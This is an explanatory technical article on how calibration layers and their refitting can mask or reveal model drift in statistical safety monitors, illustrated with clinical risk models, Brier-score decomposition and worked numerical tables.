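# Can calibration layers hide model drift from safety monitors?

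## The model, its calibration layer and the monitor

A calibration layer is a small function that adjusts a trained model's predictions before people use them. Models that estimate probabilities often rank cases sensibly but give probabilities that are too high or too low. For example, of the patients to whom a model gives a 10% risk of a disease, 20% may turn out to have it. The model's owners can correct this without retraining the model by fitting a calibration layer to its output. The layer takes the model's output, the raw score, and returns the corrected output, a probability that agrees better with observed frequencies.

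Organisations that depend on such a model often also run a safety monitor, which tracks the deployed model and raises an alarm when a chosen statistic leaves its accepted range. The monitor is meant to detect drift, in which the data or the relation between inputs and outcomes changes after deployment and the model works less well than before.

The calibration layer and the monitor can interfere with each other. A common kind of monitor compares predicted probabilities with actual outcomes, and the layer is designed to make them agree. Repeatedly refitting the layer on newer data (recalibration) can keep them in agreement even while the underlying model gets worse.

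A calibration layer can hide drift from a monitor, but only under fairly specific conditions. A layer left unchanged after deployment hides rather little, because it applies the same function to good scores and bad ones. Regularly refitting the layer can keep a calibration alarm silent while the model loses its ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones. That loss still appears in measures of ranking, and often in the layer's parameters if someone tracks them. Refitting an alarm threshold can similarly keep the alarm rate steady despite drift. Quite often, though, the layer conceals no fault, because it actually corrects the drift.

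### One prediction from scan to surgery

ADNEX is a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. It uses information such as her age and ultrasound findings. Suppose it computes a raw score of 6% for one woman. Doctors often use a decision threshold of 10%, with advanced surgery at or above it and conservative surgery below, so she gets the conservative operation.

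*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024), however, tested ADNEX on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019 and found that its scores were too low. The women had 23% more malignant tumours than the model's probabilities implied. In log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of an event divided by the probability of no event), the scores were 0.81 too low on average. A layer that only added 0.81 to the log-odds would raise the woman's 6% to about 12.5%. That is above the threshold, so she would have the larger operation.

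The outcome comes last, when a pathologist examines the tissue. The wait is short for a tumour already scheduled for removal, but longer for models that predict other outcomes. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) gives death and second cancers as outcomes that take a long follow-up to observe. Any check that needs outcomes is delayed by at least the time it takes to observe them.

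### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Discrimination is how well a model ranks the cases that have the event above those that do not. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, the probability that a random case with the event scores higher than a random case without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model can have either property without the other. Take a hundred patients, twenty of whom are ill:

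- Model A gives all hundred a risk of 20%. Its calibration is perfect and its AUC is 0.5.
- Model B gives the twenty ill patients 2% and the eighty healthy ones 1%. Its AUC is 1 and its probabilities are badly wrong.

Model B's fault is easy to underrate from the AUC alone. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) imagines a heart-attack model whose risks are all twenty times too low. The AUC is unchanged, but a patient whose true risk is 40% is told it is 2% and goes without preventive treatment. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives a milder, real example from two British models of cardiovascular risk. Their AUCs were almost equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. Yet at a 20% threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment and NICE Framingham would select 206, because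 NICE Framingham overestimated risk.

The calibration intercept and slope summarise the most common kinds of miscalibration. The intercept is the average shift in log-odds needed to correct the predictions. Zero is ideal, and ADNEX's intercept of 0.81 means that it underestimated risk on average. The slope describes the spread of the predictions. A slope below 1 means that they are too extreme, too high for patients at high risk and too low for those at low risk. ADNEX's slope was 0.93, close to the ideal of 1. Even when both values are good, predictions can still be wrong in parts of the range, and the errors can be larger in particular groups of patients.

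Standard logistic recalibration corrects the intercept and slope. Van Calster and colleagues note that it cannot improve discrimination because it leaves the patients in the same order. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in their data, and this kind of recalibration would not have raised it. Most of what a calibration layer can hide follows from this, because the layer can completely correct calibration without improving discrimination.

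Model A matters for monitoring too, because a chart of calibration error could improve when a model stops distinguishing between patients. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that, on every previously known calibration measure, replacing a set of predictions with their average never increases the measured error and often reduces it.

### Three kinds of shift

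*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) classifies the changes that can degrade a model by which part of the joint distribution of the inputs, X, and the outcome, Y, changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but patients with the same inputs have the same risk as before. For example, a clinic might apply a model trained on elderly patients to younger ones. A model whose risk estimates were exactly right would stay calibrated, but its AUC could still fall if the new patients were more alike and so harder to rank.

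In label shift, the event rate P(Y) changes but the typical findings in ill patients and in healthy patients stay the same, as happens in an outbreak. In concept shift, the relation P(Y|X) changes, as when new guidelines lead doctors to give a different diagnosis for the same findings.

Label shift has a property that the other two lack. By Bayes' rule,

odds of disease given the findings = (how many times likelier the findings are in ill than in healthy patients) × (odds of disease overall).

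Only the last factor changes. If a hospital's event rate goes from 10% to 20%, the overall odds go from 1/9 to 1/4, and every patient's odds rise by the same factor of 2.25. This adds 0.81 to each patient's log-odds, which is by coincidence the size of ADNEX's shift. If the probabilities were right before, adding this constant to every patient's score makes them right again, and the expected AUC stays the same. A single constant can't be relied on to correct a concept shift, which may raise the risk of some patients and lower that of others.

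### Where a monitor can take its readings

A monitor can take its statistic from any of five points between the scan and the pathology report, and that choice largely determines what the calibration layer can hide from it.

1. The inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* describes charts of how far each new image lies from the average training image. Such a chart needs no outcomes and sits upstream of the layer, so recalibration cannot affect it. But inputs can change harmlessly, and a pure concept shift leaves them as they were.

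2. The raw scores. Their average and spread are available at once. When outcomes arrive, the same scores yield the model's AUC and its uncorrected intercept and slope.

3. The corrected outputs. A hospital that buys a finished product may have access to nothing earlier than this. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study on chest X-rays, the researchers tracked how often each vendor's program reported each finding, adjusted for the patients' age and sex, as a stand-in for drift.

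4. Outcomes compared with corrected outputs. This is the most direct test of what users receive, and the one that a refitted layer disturbs most. It has a further difficulty in medicine. If a warning prompts treatment and the treatment works, the predicted event never happens and the warning counts as an error. Feng and colleagues observe that the more effective the model is, the faster its performance will appear to decay.

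5. The layer's own parameters. A large neural network is awkward to monitor directly with methods built for small statistical models. A logistic recalibration has only an intercept and a slope, and Feng and colleagues point out that those methods do work on it. If each refit needs a bigger shift or a stronger stretch than the last, something upstream is moving.

### Control charts

The usual tool at any of these places is the control chart, which manufacturers have used since the 1920s. It plots a statistic over time around a centre line, with an upper and a lower control limit, and a point outside the limits prompts a search for the cause. Many charts put the limits three standard deviations from the centre. According to NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, a page of the American standards institute's statistics handbook, a stable process with normally distributed readings crosses such limits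 by chance about 27 times in 10,000. If the readings are also independent, the average run length, meaning the mean number of observations before the chart signals, is about 370 when nothing is wrong. According to the same page, a long run of points on one side of the centre line also needs explaining, even if they are all inside the limits.

Three types of control chart recur in work on deployed models. A Shewhart chart tests each new reading by itself. This makes it simple, but *VODCA*, a paper on industrial process monitoring, notes that it is insensitive to small or slow changes. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up departures from the target, so many small ones in the same direction eventually push the total past the limit. An EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) chart plots an average of all readings so far, with the most weight on recent ones.

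Feng and colleagues simulated a program that forecasts low blood pressure and changed the relation between inputs and outcome at the thirtieth patient. A CUSUM chart raised an alarm at the thirty-fifth. Monitors used in practice are often cruder. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) lists periodic recalibration schedules and simple alert thresholds among the common practices, and notes that testing calibration daily at the 5% significance level will almost certainly produce false alarms within a year. Repeated false alarms give staff a motive to keep refitting until the alarms stop.

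### Masking and repair

Masking occurs when the calibration layer's correction keeps a monitor's statistic in range while the model's quality falls. An in-range statistic alone does not establish masking, as two hypothetical bad years at the same hospital show.

In one year the referral pattern changes, and the share of malignant tumours among the women examined rises from 10% to 20%. Nothing else changes. The hospital refits the calibration layer, which now adds 0.81 to every log-odds, and each woman again receives the right probability. The refit repairs the output, and the only thing that can be lost is the record that the event rate doubled.

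In the other year, a new ultrasound machine gives noisier measurements, so the raw scores carry less information about which tumours are malignant. The hospital refits the layer, which pulls the corrected outputs towards the average because the observed frequencies are now closer to it. Among women given a 15% risk, about 15% still have cancer. But that group now includes some women who would have had 40% on the old machine and others who would have had 3% and been spared the larger operation. This is masking, because a chart that compares corrected outputs with outcomes looks the same in both years.

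The lost record in the referral year is a smaller harm, but it can matter. The hospital would want to know why the event rate doubled, which might be because patients were sicker or because pathologists changed how they grade tissue. For this reason, Swaminathan and colleagues argue that people should look for the cause before they adjust, though they accept that recalibration is often the right response once the cause is found.

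### What gets refitted, and how often

How much room there is for masking depends on which part of the arrangement changes after deployment.

Some calibration layers are fitted only once. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) describes one such procedure, which trains the model, checks its calibration, recalibrates it if necessary, and then runs a CUSUM chart on the recalibrated predictions and the outcomes until the chart signals. The correction stays fixed once monitoring starts, so later drift passes through an unchanging function before it reaches the chart.

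Other layers get refitted, either on a schedule or continuously as outcomes come in. Advertising firms have reason to do this with models that predict clicks, because outcomes are plentiful and arrive quickly. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) reports that recalibrating on a recent slice of data usually works when the raw model is miscalibrated, and sometimes does harm. With refitting, the correction follows the drift, and a calibration chart measures the error left after the latest refit.

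In detectors, operators may recalibrate by resetting the alarm threshold so that the alarm rate returns to a target. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes an anomaly detector that works this way. The paper reports that a gradual rise in false positives was a usable sign of drift, and that recalibrating a model from 2015 on a baseline from 2017 brought the false-positive rate back under control. Resetting the threshold need not change the probabilities, but it holds steady the same rate that had been showing operators the drift.

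## What a fixed calibration layer can and cannot hide

What a calibration layer can hide when nobody refits it depends mostly on whether it keeps different raw scores different.

### Four common layers

For a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, let p be the raw score, z the same score in log-odds, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) the function that turns log-odds back into a probability. The corrected output q is then:

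- Intercept-only correction: q = σ(z + b)
- Platt scaling: q = σ(az + b)
- Temperature scaling: q = σ(z/T)
- Isotonic regression: q = f(p), where f is a staircase that never goes down

Intercept-only correction is the constant shift from the ADNEX example. Platt scaling, another name for standard logistic recalibration, shifts the log-odds and also stretches or compresses them. Temperature scaling stretches or compresses them without a shift, and a T above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%. Engineers usually choose a, b and T to make the observed outcomes as likely as possible. Isotonic regression minimises the squared difference between the corrected outputs and the outcomes, coded as 0 and 1, so the height of each step is the observed frequency among the cases on it.

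These corrections can be drastic. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* gives the example of an image classifier that separates vehicles from animals. The correction's fitted slope of 0.17, together with a small shift, turns a raw score of 99.9% into about 74%.

A model with three or more classes produces one number per class, called a logit. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by T before the model converts them into probabilities. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this is equivalent to raising each class's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The paper traces the method to the statistician D. R. Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether a set of probabilities was calibrated.

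### What the correction preserves

For a yes-or-no model, the first three layers are strictly increasing as long as the slope a is positive, so they leave the AUC unchanged. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, point out that this holds for every population, which means the raw and corrected AUCs stay equal under drift. If a worse ultrasound machine lowers the AUC of the raw scores from 0.91 to 0.80, the AUC of the corrected outputs also falls from 0.91 to 0.80.

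The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, a common statistic for comparing this month's scores with last year's, has the same property. It is the largest difference, over all cut-offs, between the shares of the two samples that lie below the cut-off. Suppose 30% of last year's raw scores and 50% of this month's are below 0.2, and the layer turns 0.2 into 0.35. Then 30% of last year's corrected outputs and 50% of this month's are below 0.35. Every cut-off on the raw scale corresponds to one on the corrected scale in this way, so the largest difference stays the same.

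These layers are also invertible. Anyone who knows a and b can recover the raw score, apart from rounding, by subtracting b from the corrected log-odds and dividing by a. A fixed invertible layer therefore cannot remove a shift from the distribution of scores.

Temperature scaling behaves differently when there are three or more classes. Dividing all of a case's logits by the same T keeps their order, so the top class and the model's accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other layer that is linear in the logits has this property. The order between cases can change, however. Take two images with these raw probabilities:

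- Image A: 50%, 49% and 1%
- Image B: 52%, 24% and 24%

Before calibration, the model is more confident about B than about A. With T = 2, its top probability becomes 47% for A and 42% for B. The order reverses because softening raises the probabilities of both of B's rival classes but of only one serious rival of A's. A monitor that records only the top probability can therefore get a different Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance after calibration, or a different AUC for separating right predictions from wrong ones. A monitor that stores all the class probabilities can recover the original ones by raising them to the power T and rescaling.

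Isotonic regression does lose information. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes its output as piecewise constant, so all the scores on one flat stretch become the same number. Suppose the layer turns every score between 10% and 30% into 20%. If drift moves a group of patients from 12% to 28%, their corrected outputs stay at 20%, and a monitor placed after the layer cannot detect the change. Ties also affect the AUC. An ill patient at 28% and a healthy one at 12% are correctly ranked before the layer, but afterwards they are tied and count as only half a pair. The layer cannot increase the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, but it can reduce it. The loss is worst when the calibration set is small, because the function then tends to have a few wide steps.

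### The apparent size of a shift

Even an invertible layer can change how large a shift looks. For example, if a dirty lens lowers a yes-or-no model's typical raw confidence from 0.999 to 0.990, the log-odds fall from 6.91 to 4.60. A layer with T = 2 halves both numbers, to 3.45 and 2.30, which correspond to probabilities of 0.969 and 0.909. The drop in confidence is therefore about 0.06 after calibration, compared with 0.009 before. If the alarm limit is a drop of 0.03, a monitor would miss the shift in the raw scores but detect it in the corrected outputs.

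In the middle of the range, the effect reverses. A raw fall from 0.60 to 0.50 is halved, to a fall from 0.55 to 0.50. With T = 2, the layer magnifies small changes above about 0.89 or below about 0.11 and shrinks those in between. A team that adds a layer but keeps its old alarm limits may therefore accidentally make its monitor less sensitive.

The remedy is to set the limits from the corrected outputs, preferably in log-odds. Platt scaling multiplies both the shift and the standard deviation of the log-odds by a, so a Shewhart chart with limits at three standard deviations signals at the same moments whether it tracks the log-odds before or after the layer.

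Averages of corrected probabilities can also hide drift, because the layer is nonlinear on the probability scale. Suppose every raw score is 10% in one month, while in the next month half the scores are 1% and half are 32%. The raw average rises from 10% to 16.5%, but with T = 2 the corrected average is 25% in both months. Such a close cancellation would be unusual in practice, but it is a good reason to chart more than the average. A chart of the spread would reveal this change immediately.

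### Temperature scaling under dataset shift

The algebra shows that a fixed layer passes on most drift, but it doesn't show how wrong the corrected outputs become. Experiments on dataset shift measure this, usually with the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers group predictions by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by group size.

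Temperature scaling works very well on data similar to the calibration set. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models that moderate content, reports a similar effect on four open models. On the half of the data not used for fitting, their ECE was between 0.125 and 0.198 before scaling and between 0.035 and 0.051 afterwards.

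In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether this success continues when the data change. They trained each network on ordinary data, fitted the temperature on ordinary validation data, and tested the combination on altered data without refitting anything. They altered the photographs in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities each. In Criteo, a set of advertising records, they replaced a growing share of the category labels with random ones. They also tested ensembles, which average the predictions of ten separately trained networks.

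| ECE across the altered versions | No layer | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, lower quartile | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Criteo, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |

The fixed temperature helped on photographs, but less as conditions got worse. It removed about 60% of the error at CIFAR-10's lower quartile and less than 40% at the upper quartile. It increased the error on the advertising data.

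These results are fairly reassuring for someone watching a monitor. Between the lower and upper quartiles on CIFAR-10, the ECE of the raw scores grows fivefold and that of the corrected outputs eightfold. The layer lowers the initial error, and relative to that lower baseline the deterioration is, if anything, easier to see. Drift was also visible in hospital data. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested models with fixed Platt layers on patients from later years. The calibration curves for sepsis and delirium moved while the AUC held steady.

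### What newer studies add

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, got a worse result with satellite and aerial images. They tested 16 pretrained image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, each with a small classifier trained on top. They fitted every temperature on 400 clean images and then added simulated cloud, motion blur or sensor noise. At the third of five cloud levels, temperature scaling made practically no difference. The average ECE was 0.400 without it and 0.403 with it for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery, and 0.241 and 0.251 for general-purpose encoders.

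Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 0.15 and the models remained overconfident. Refusing to answer the least confident 10% of cases no longer improved accuracy. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that confidence could not reveal the shift in their experiments, and suggest looking instead at the encoder's internal representation of the image, which changed as the cloud thickened. I would not blame the calibration layer for this failure, since confidence was already a poor guide before the correction.

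Similar problems occur with language models. Afrin and Shihab studied judges, models that estimate the probability that another model's answer is correct. They fitted a calibration layer on one kind of task, such as mathematics, and applied it to another, such as summarisation. Platt scaling fitted on the first task had a harm rate of 0.34, compared with 0.09 for a temperature fitted on just 16 labelled answers from the new task. Each transfer had only 24 test answers, so these figures are more informative as averages than for any particular judge. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that temperature scaling reduced the overconfidence of Mistral-7B, an open language model, on unfamiliar data but did not eliminate it.

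Afrin and Shihab also tested whether the difference in a model's accuracy between the two tasks could predict whether a layer would transfer. The correlation between that difference and transfer failure was only 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. A drop in accuracy matters in its own right, but it is a poor guide to whether the probabilities are still usable.

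### Layers fitted with shift in mind

An ordinary calibration layer has no shifted data to learn from, so several researchers have tried to supply some. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) uses labelled data from several domains, such as different hospitals or cameras, to learn how the right temperature varies between them. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues consider this highly impractical because the known domains have to resemble the shifts that come later.

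Roschewitz and colleagues compared ten kinds of calibration layer on eight image tasks, using 420 trained models. Most of the data shifts were real, such as chest X-rays from another source, mammograms from other scanners, and tissue samples with a different stain. The most effective method for a single model was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary images. Layers fitted this way were the best calibrated under shift on all eight tasks. Plain temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a method designed for shifted data.

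This is probably because the network makes confident but worthless guesses about textures, so fitting on them produces a more cautious layer. On several tasks, this caution made calibration clearly worse on unshifted images. Adding textures also failed with ensembles, often making their calibration worse.

Another method in the comparison, density-aware calibration, gives each image its own temperature based on how far it is from familiar images in the network's internal representation. It helped substantially on mammograms, did harm on tissue samples when used with some layers, and made little difference on several other tasks.

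The invariances above do not hold for a layer like this, even if nobody refits it. Two images with the same raw score can get different corrected outputs, so the AUC and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance can rise or fall. In principle this could help a monitor, because the layer would lower confidence on unfamiliar images whose raw scores had stayed high.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

In the cases considered so far, the fixed layer hides little drift, except where isotonic calibration merges different scores. The layer is much more misleading when a monitor treats the layer's output as evidence of accuracy.

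Some teams do this because outcomes arrive late or never. If a model makes ten predictions with a calibrated confidence of 90%, about nine should be right, so the average calibrated confidence is an estimate of the model's accuracy. NannyML's *Estimating Model Performance Without Labels*, an article from a vendor of monitoring software, works through the procedure for a model that predicts loan defaults:

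1. Fit a calibration layer on past applicants whose outcomes are known.
2. For each new applicant, compute the chance that the model's decision is right. This is q if the model predicts a default and 1 − q if it does not.
3. Average these chances over all the new applicants.

In the article's simulation, incomes change but the risk at each income stays the same. More applicants now fall where the model is confident, so estimated accuracy rises from 69% to 76%. The estimate uses no new outcomes, and it is more informative than a chart of the inputs, which would show a change but not whether it was harmful.

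The estimate depends on the layer's accuracy, though, and a fixed layer can become inaccurate even when the risk of each kind of applicant stays the same. NannyML gives the example of a group with a corrected default risk of 20%, half of them women with a true risk of 4% and half of them men with a true risk of 36%. If only women apply in future, the layer still returns 20%, although the true risk is 4%. The model predicts no default for anyone in this group, so the estimator reports an accuracy of 80% whether only women or only men apply. The true accuracy is 96% if only women apply and 64% if only men do.

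NannyML's remedy is importance weighting, which refits the layer on the old labelled data and gives more weight to applicants who resemble the new ones. Afrin and Shihab prove that this works for covariate shift if the weights are exact and the old data include every kind of case found in the new data. In practice the weights are estimates, and no weighting of old outcomes can correct a concept shift.

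The estimator fails completely under concept shift. Suppose a platform uses a model to find posts that break its rules. In a typical batch of 1,000 posts, 500 get a corrected output of 90% and 500 get 10%. The layer is well calibrated, so 450 posts in the first group break the rules and 50 in the second do. The model flags the first group, and its accuracy is 90%. The estimator also gives 90%.

Now the platform changes its rules, allowing some posts it used to remove and banning some it used to allow. People keep writing the same kinds of posts, so the scores do not change. Among the next 1,000 posts, only 300 of the flagged posts break the new rules, and 100 of the unflagged posts also break them.

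| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with a corrected output of 90% | 500 | 500 |
| Rule-breaking posts among them | 450 | 300 |
| Posts with a corrected output of 10% | 500 | 500 |
| Rule-breaking posts among them | 50 | 100 |
| Estimated accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Actual accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.71 |

This is the main way a fixed layer misleads. The raw scores would not have shown the change either, but few people would read an uncalibrated average as a measure of accuracy. People trust the 90% because the layer was fitted to outcomes, but those outcomes were collected under the old rules.

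An input shift can have the same result if the model stays confident while it fails. On Lehmann and colleagues' cloudy images, the average confidence of the corrected outputs could exceed accuracy by up to 40 percentage points, and an estimator of this kind would have overstated accuracy by the same amount.

A more sophisticated layer cannot solve the problem in general. Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration on new data using only old labels and unlabelled new cases, unless it makes assumptions about how the outcomes behave. For example, suppose two possible futures look identical until the outcomes arrive, but the event occurs in 75% of cases in one and 25% in the other. Any single predicted probability will be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

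Some methods assume less. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) chooses a new temperature on the unlabelled data so that a large pretrained model's predictions resemble those of a smaller reference model. But the reference model also tends to become overconfident under shift. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) counts how often the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold and uses that count to derive a lower bound on the error rate. The bound requires uncertainty to separate likely mistakes from likely successes, but it does not require calibrated probabilities. An alarm from such a monitor is good evidence of a problem, but the absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that the model is working well. On the platform with the new rules, for example, the model's uncertainty is unchanged, so the bound would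 not rise.

A small sample of new outcomes is more useful here than a better estimator. If the platform's staff check 50 random posts, a model with 90% accuracy should get about 45 right, give or take about two. At 70% accuracy it would get about 35 right, and the staff would have good reason to stop trusting the estimate.

The table below assumes a monitor that sees only the corrected outputs of a fixed calibration layer. The first two rows cover drift that changes the model's scores. A pure concept shift does not change the scores, so the statistics in those rows cannot detect it, with or without a calibration layer.

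| Monitor statistic | Intercept-only or Platt, yes-or-no model | Temperature, three or more classes | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between two periods | Visible, same size as in the raw scores | Usually visible in the top confidence, but the size can differ | Partly visible; movement within a step disappears |
| Average score with an absolute limit | Usually visible, but larger or smaller than in the raw scores | Usually visible, but larger or smaller | Partly visible; movement within a step disappears |
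| AUC (needs outcomes) | Visible, same value as for the raw scores | Visible, but the value for separating right from wrong predictions can differ | Usually visible, but ties change the value |
| Accuracy (needs outcomes) | Visible | Visible, same value as without the layer | Visible |
| Calibration error (needs outcomes) | Visible | Visible | Visible if event rates on the steps change |
| Average confidence read as accuracy | Concept shift hidden | Concept shift hidden | Concept shift hidden |

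## How regular refitting keeps calibration measures clean while the model weakens

A fixed calibration layer passes most drift on to the monitor, but one that a hospital refits every month or year adjusts to the drift. The Brier score makes it easy to see what each refit fixes and what it doesn't, because it measures calibration and discrimination together and splits exactly into separate parts.

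### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A prediction of 60% scores 0.4² = 0.16 if the patient has the event and 0.6² = 0.36 if not.

To split the score, put all patients with the same predicted probability into one group. Group k contains a share w_k of the patients, its predicted probability is q_k and its observed event rate is o_k. The event rate among all patients is ō. Within the group, the average squared difference is (q_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k). Here (q_k − o_k)² comes from the error in the probability, while o_k(1 − o_k) remains even when the probability is right, because some members of the group have the event and others do not. Averaging over the groups and rearranging gives

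Brier score = Σ w_k(q_k − o_k)² − Σ w_k(o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits this result to Murphy, who published it in 1973. The terms have names:

- Reliability, Σ w_k(q_k − o_k)², is the calibration error. Despite the name, zero is best.
- Resolution, Σ w_k(o_k − ō)², is the spread of the groups' event rates around the overall rate. Higher is better, because the formula subtracts it.
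- Uncertainty, ō(1 − ō), depends only on the event rate. It is also the Brier score of someone who predicts ō for everybody, so a model beats that constant prediction only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term.

A calibration layer sets the q_k, which appear only in the reliability term. Resolution depends on how patients are grouped and on their outcomes. A refit can change a whole group's prediction from 60% to 30%, but it cannot divide the group, because all its members had the same raw score. At most it can merge groups, as isotonic regression does, and merging never raises resolution. The best possible refit therefore sets every q_k equal to o_k, which leaves a Brier score of uncertainty minus resolution.

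The argument also holds for measures other than squared error. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split to every strictly proper score, meaning any measure on which only the true probability gives the best average result. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove that recalibration can improve only the reliability term of such a score. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, use the same fact to measure how well a model separates the classes. Their measure is the loss that remains after the best possible correction, which they estimate by fitting a calibration layer and scoring the result.

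People's reliability can also improve with little gain in resolution. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether white blood cells were cancerous. One group practised with a model that displayed cautious probabilities, and its members mostly learned to be less certain. When they later worked without the model, their reliability term had improved from 0.063 to about 0.041, but their resolution had risen by only 0.010, which was not clearly more than in the other groups.

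### Why a refitted layer passes a test on its own data

Monitors often summarise calibration by the intercept and slope instead of the reliability term. If a monitor calculates these on the same data used to fit a logistic recalibration, the fitting equations ensure that the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1, which are the ideal values.

Let patient i have raw log-odds z_i and outcome y_i. The layer returns q_i = σ(az_i + b). At the values of a and b that maximise the likelihood of the outcomes, the derivatives of the log-likelihood with respect to b and a are zero:

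Σ(y_i − q_i) = 0

Σ z_i(y_i − q_i) = 0

The equation for b makes the corrected probabilities add up to the number of events, and the equation for a removes any linear trend in the remaining errors along the raw log-odds.

The monitor then fits its own logistic curve to the corrected outputs, σ(c(az_i + b) + d), and reports c as the slope and d as the intercept. Suppose c = 1 and d = 0. The monitor's curve then returns q_i unchanged, and its fitting equations become

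Σ(y_i − q_i) = 0

Σ(az_i + b)(y_i − q_i) = 0.

The upper equation is the layer's equation for b. The lower one is a times the layer's equation for a, plus b times its equation for b, so it also holds. The log-likelihood has a single peak as long as the corrected outputs vary, so no other values of c and d can fit better. The monitor's slope must therefore be 1 and its intercept 0, however weak the model is. Edlinger, van Smeden and colleagues (2021) note in *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* that, in general, an ordinary logistic regression for a yes-or-no outcome has these values by definition on its development data.

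The guarantee covers only the errors the layer has parameters to correct. An intercept-only correction satisfies Σ(y_i − q_i) = 0 but not the other equation, so the monitor can still find a bad slope. Isotonic regression gives a broader guarantee, because each step of the fitted function equals the observed event rate among the cases on it. If the monitor groups patients by step, it will measure a calibration error of exactly zero.

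The obvious precaution is to score each new batch of patients before using it for a refit. Ogero, Ndiritu and colleagues did this in *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* (2023), with a model that predicts death in children with pneumonia. They refitted its intercept and slope on 30,343 children admitted to Kenyan hospitals from 2014 to 2018, then tested it on 20,326 admitted from 2019 to 2021. On the earlier children, the corrected model's intercept was 0.04, with a confidence interval that included zero. On the later ones, the intercept was 0.13 and the slope 1.08, so the corrected risks were again somewhat too low. Mortality had risen from 8.1% to 9.6%. The AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.75, which neither the intercept nor the slope would have shown.

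Keeping the data for measuring calibration separate from the data for refitting takes some care when one program handles both. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy*, the review by Guan and colleagues, describes a detector that tracks calibration error, flags drift when the error passes a threshold, and selects recent stable data for recalibration. If such a program reported its calibration error on the same data it had just selected and fitted, the error would almost automatically be low.

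### A thousand patients before and after drift

For example, a model might sort 1,000 patients into two groups, giving 200 of them a 60% risk of an event and the other 800 a 10% risk. At first these probabilities are exactly right, so 120 patients in the high-risk group and 80 in the low-risk group have the event. Then the relation between the findings and the outcome weakens. The model still puts 200 patients in the high-risk group, but now only 30% of them (60 patients) have the event, compared with 17.5% of the rest (140 patients). The overall rate is still 20%.

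| | Before drift | After drift, no refit | After drift, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk group: predicted and observed | 60% and 60% | 60% and 30% | 30% and 30% |
| Low-risk group: predicted and observed | 10% and 10% | 10% and 17.5% | 17.5% and 17.5% |
| Reliability term | 0 | 0.0225 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.04 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.1575 |
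| AUC | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Mean prediction | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1 | 1 | 1 |
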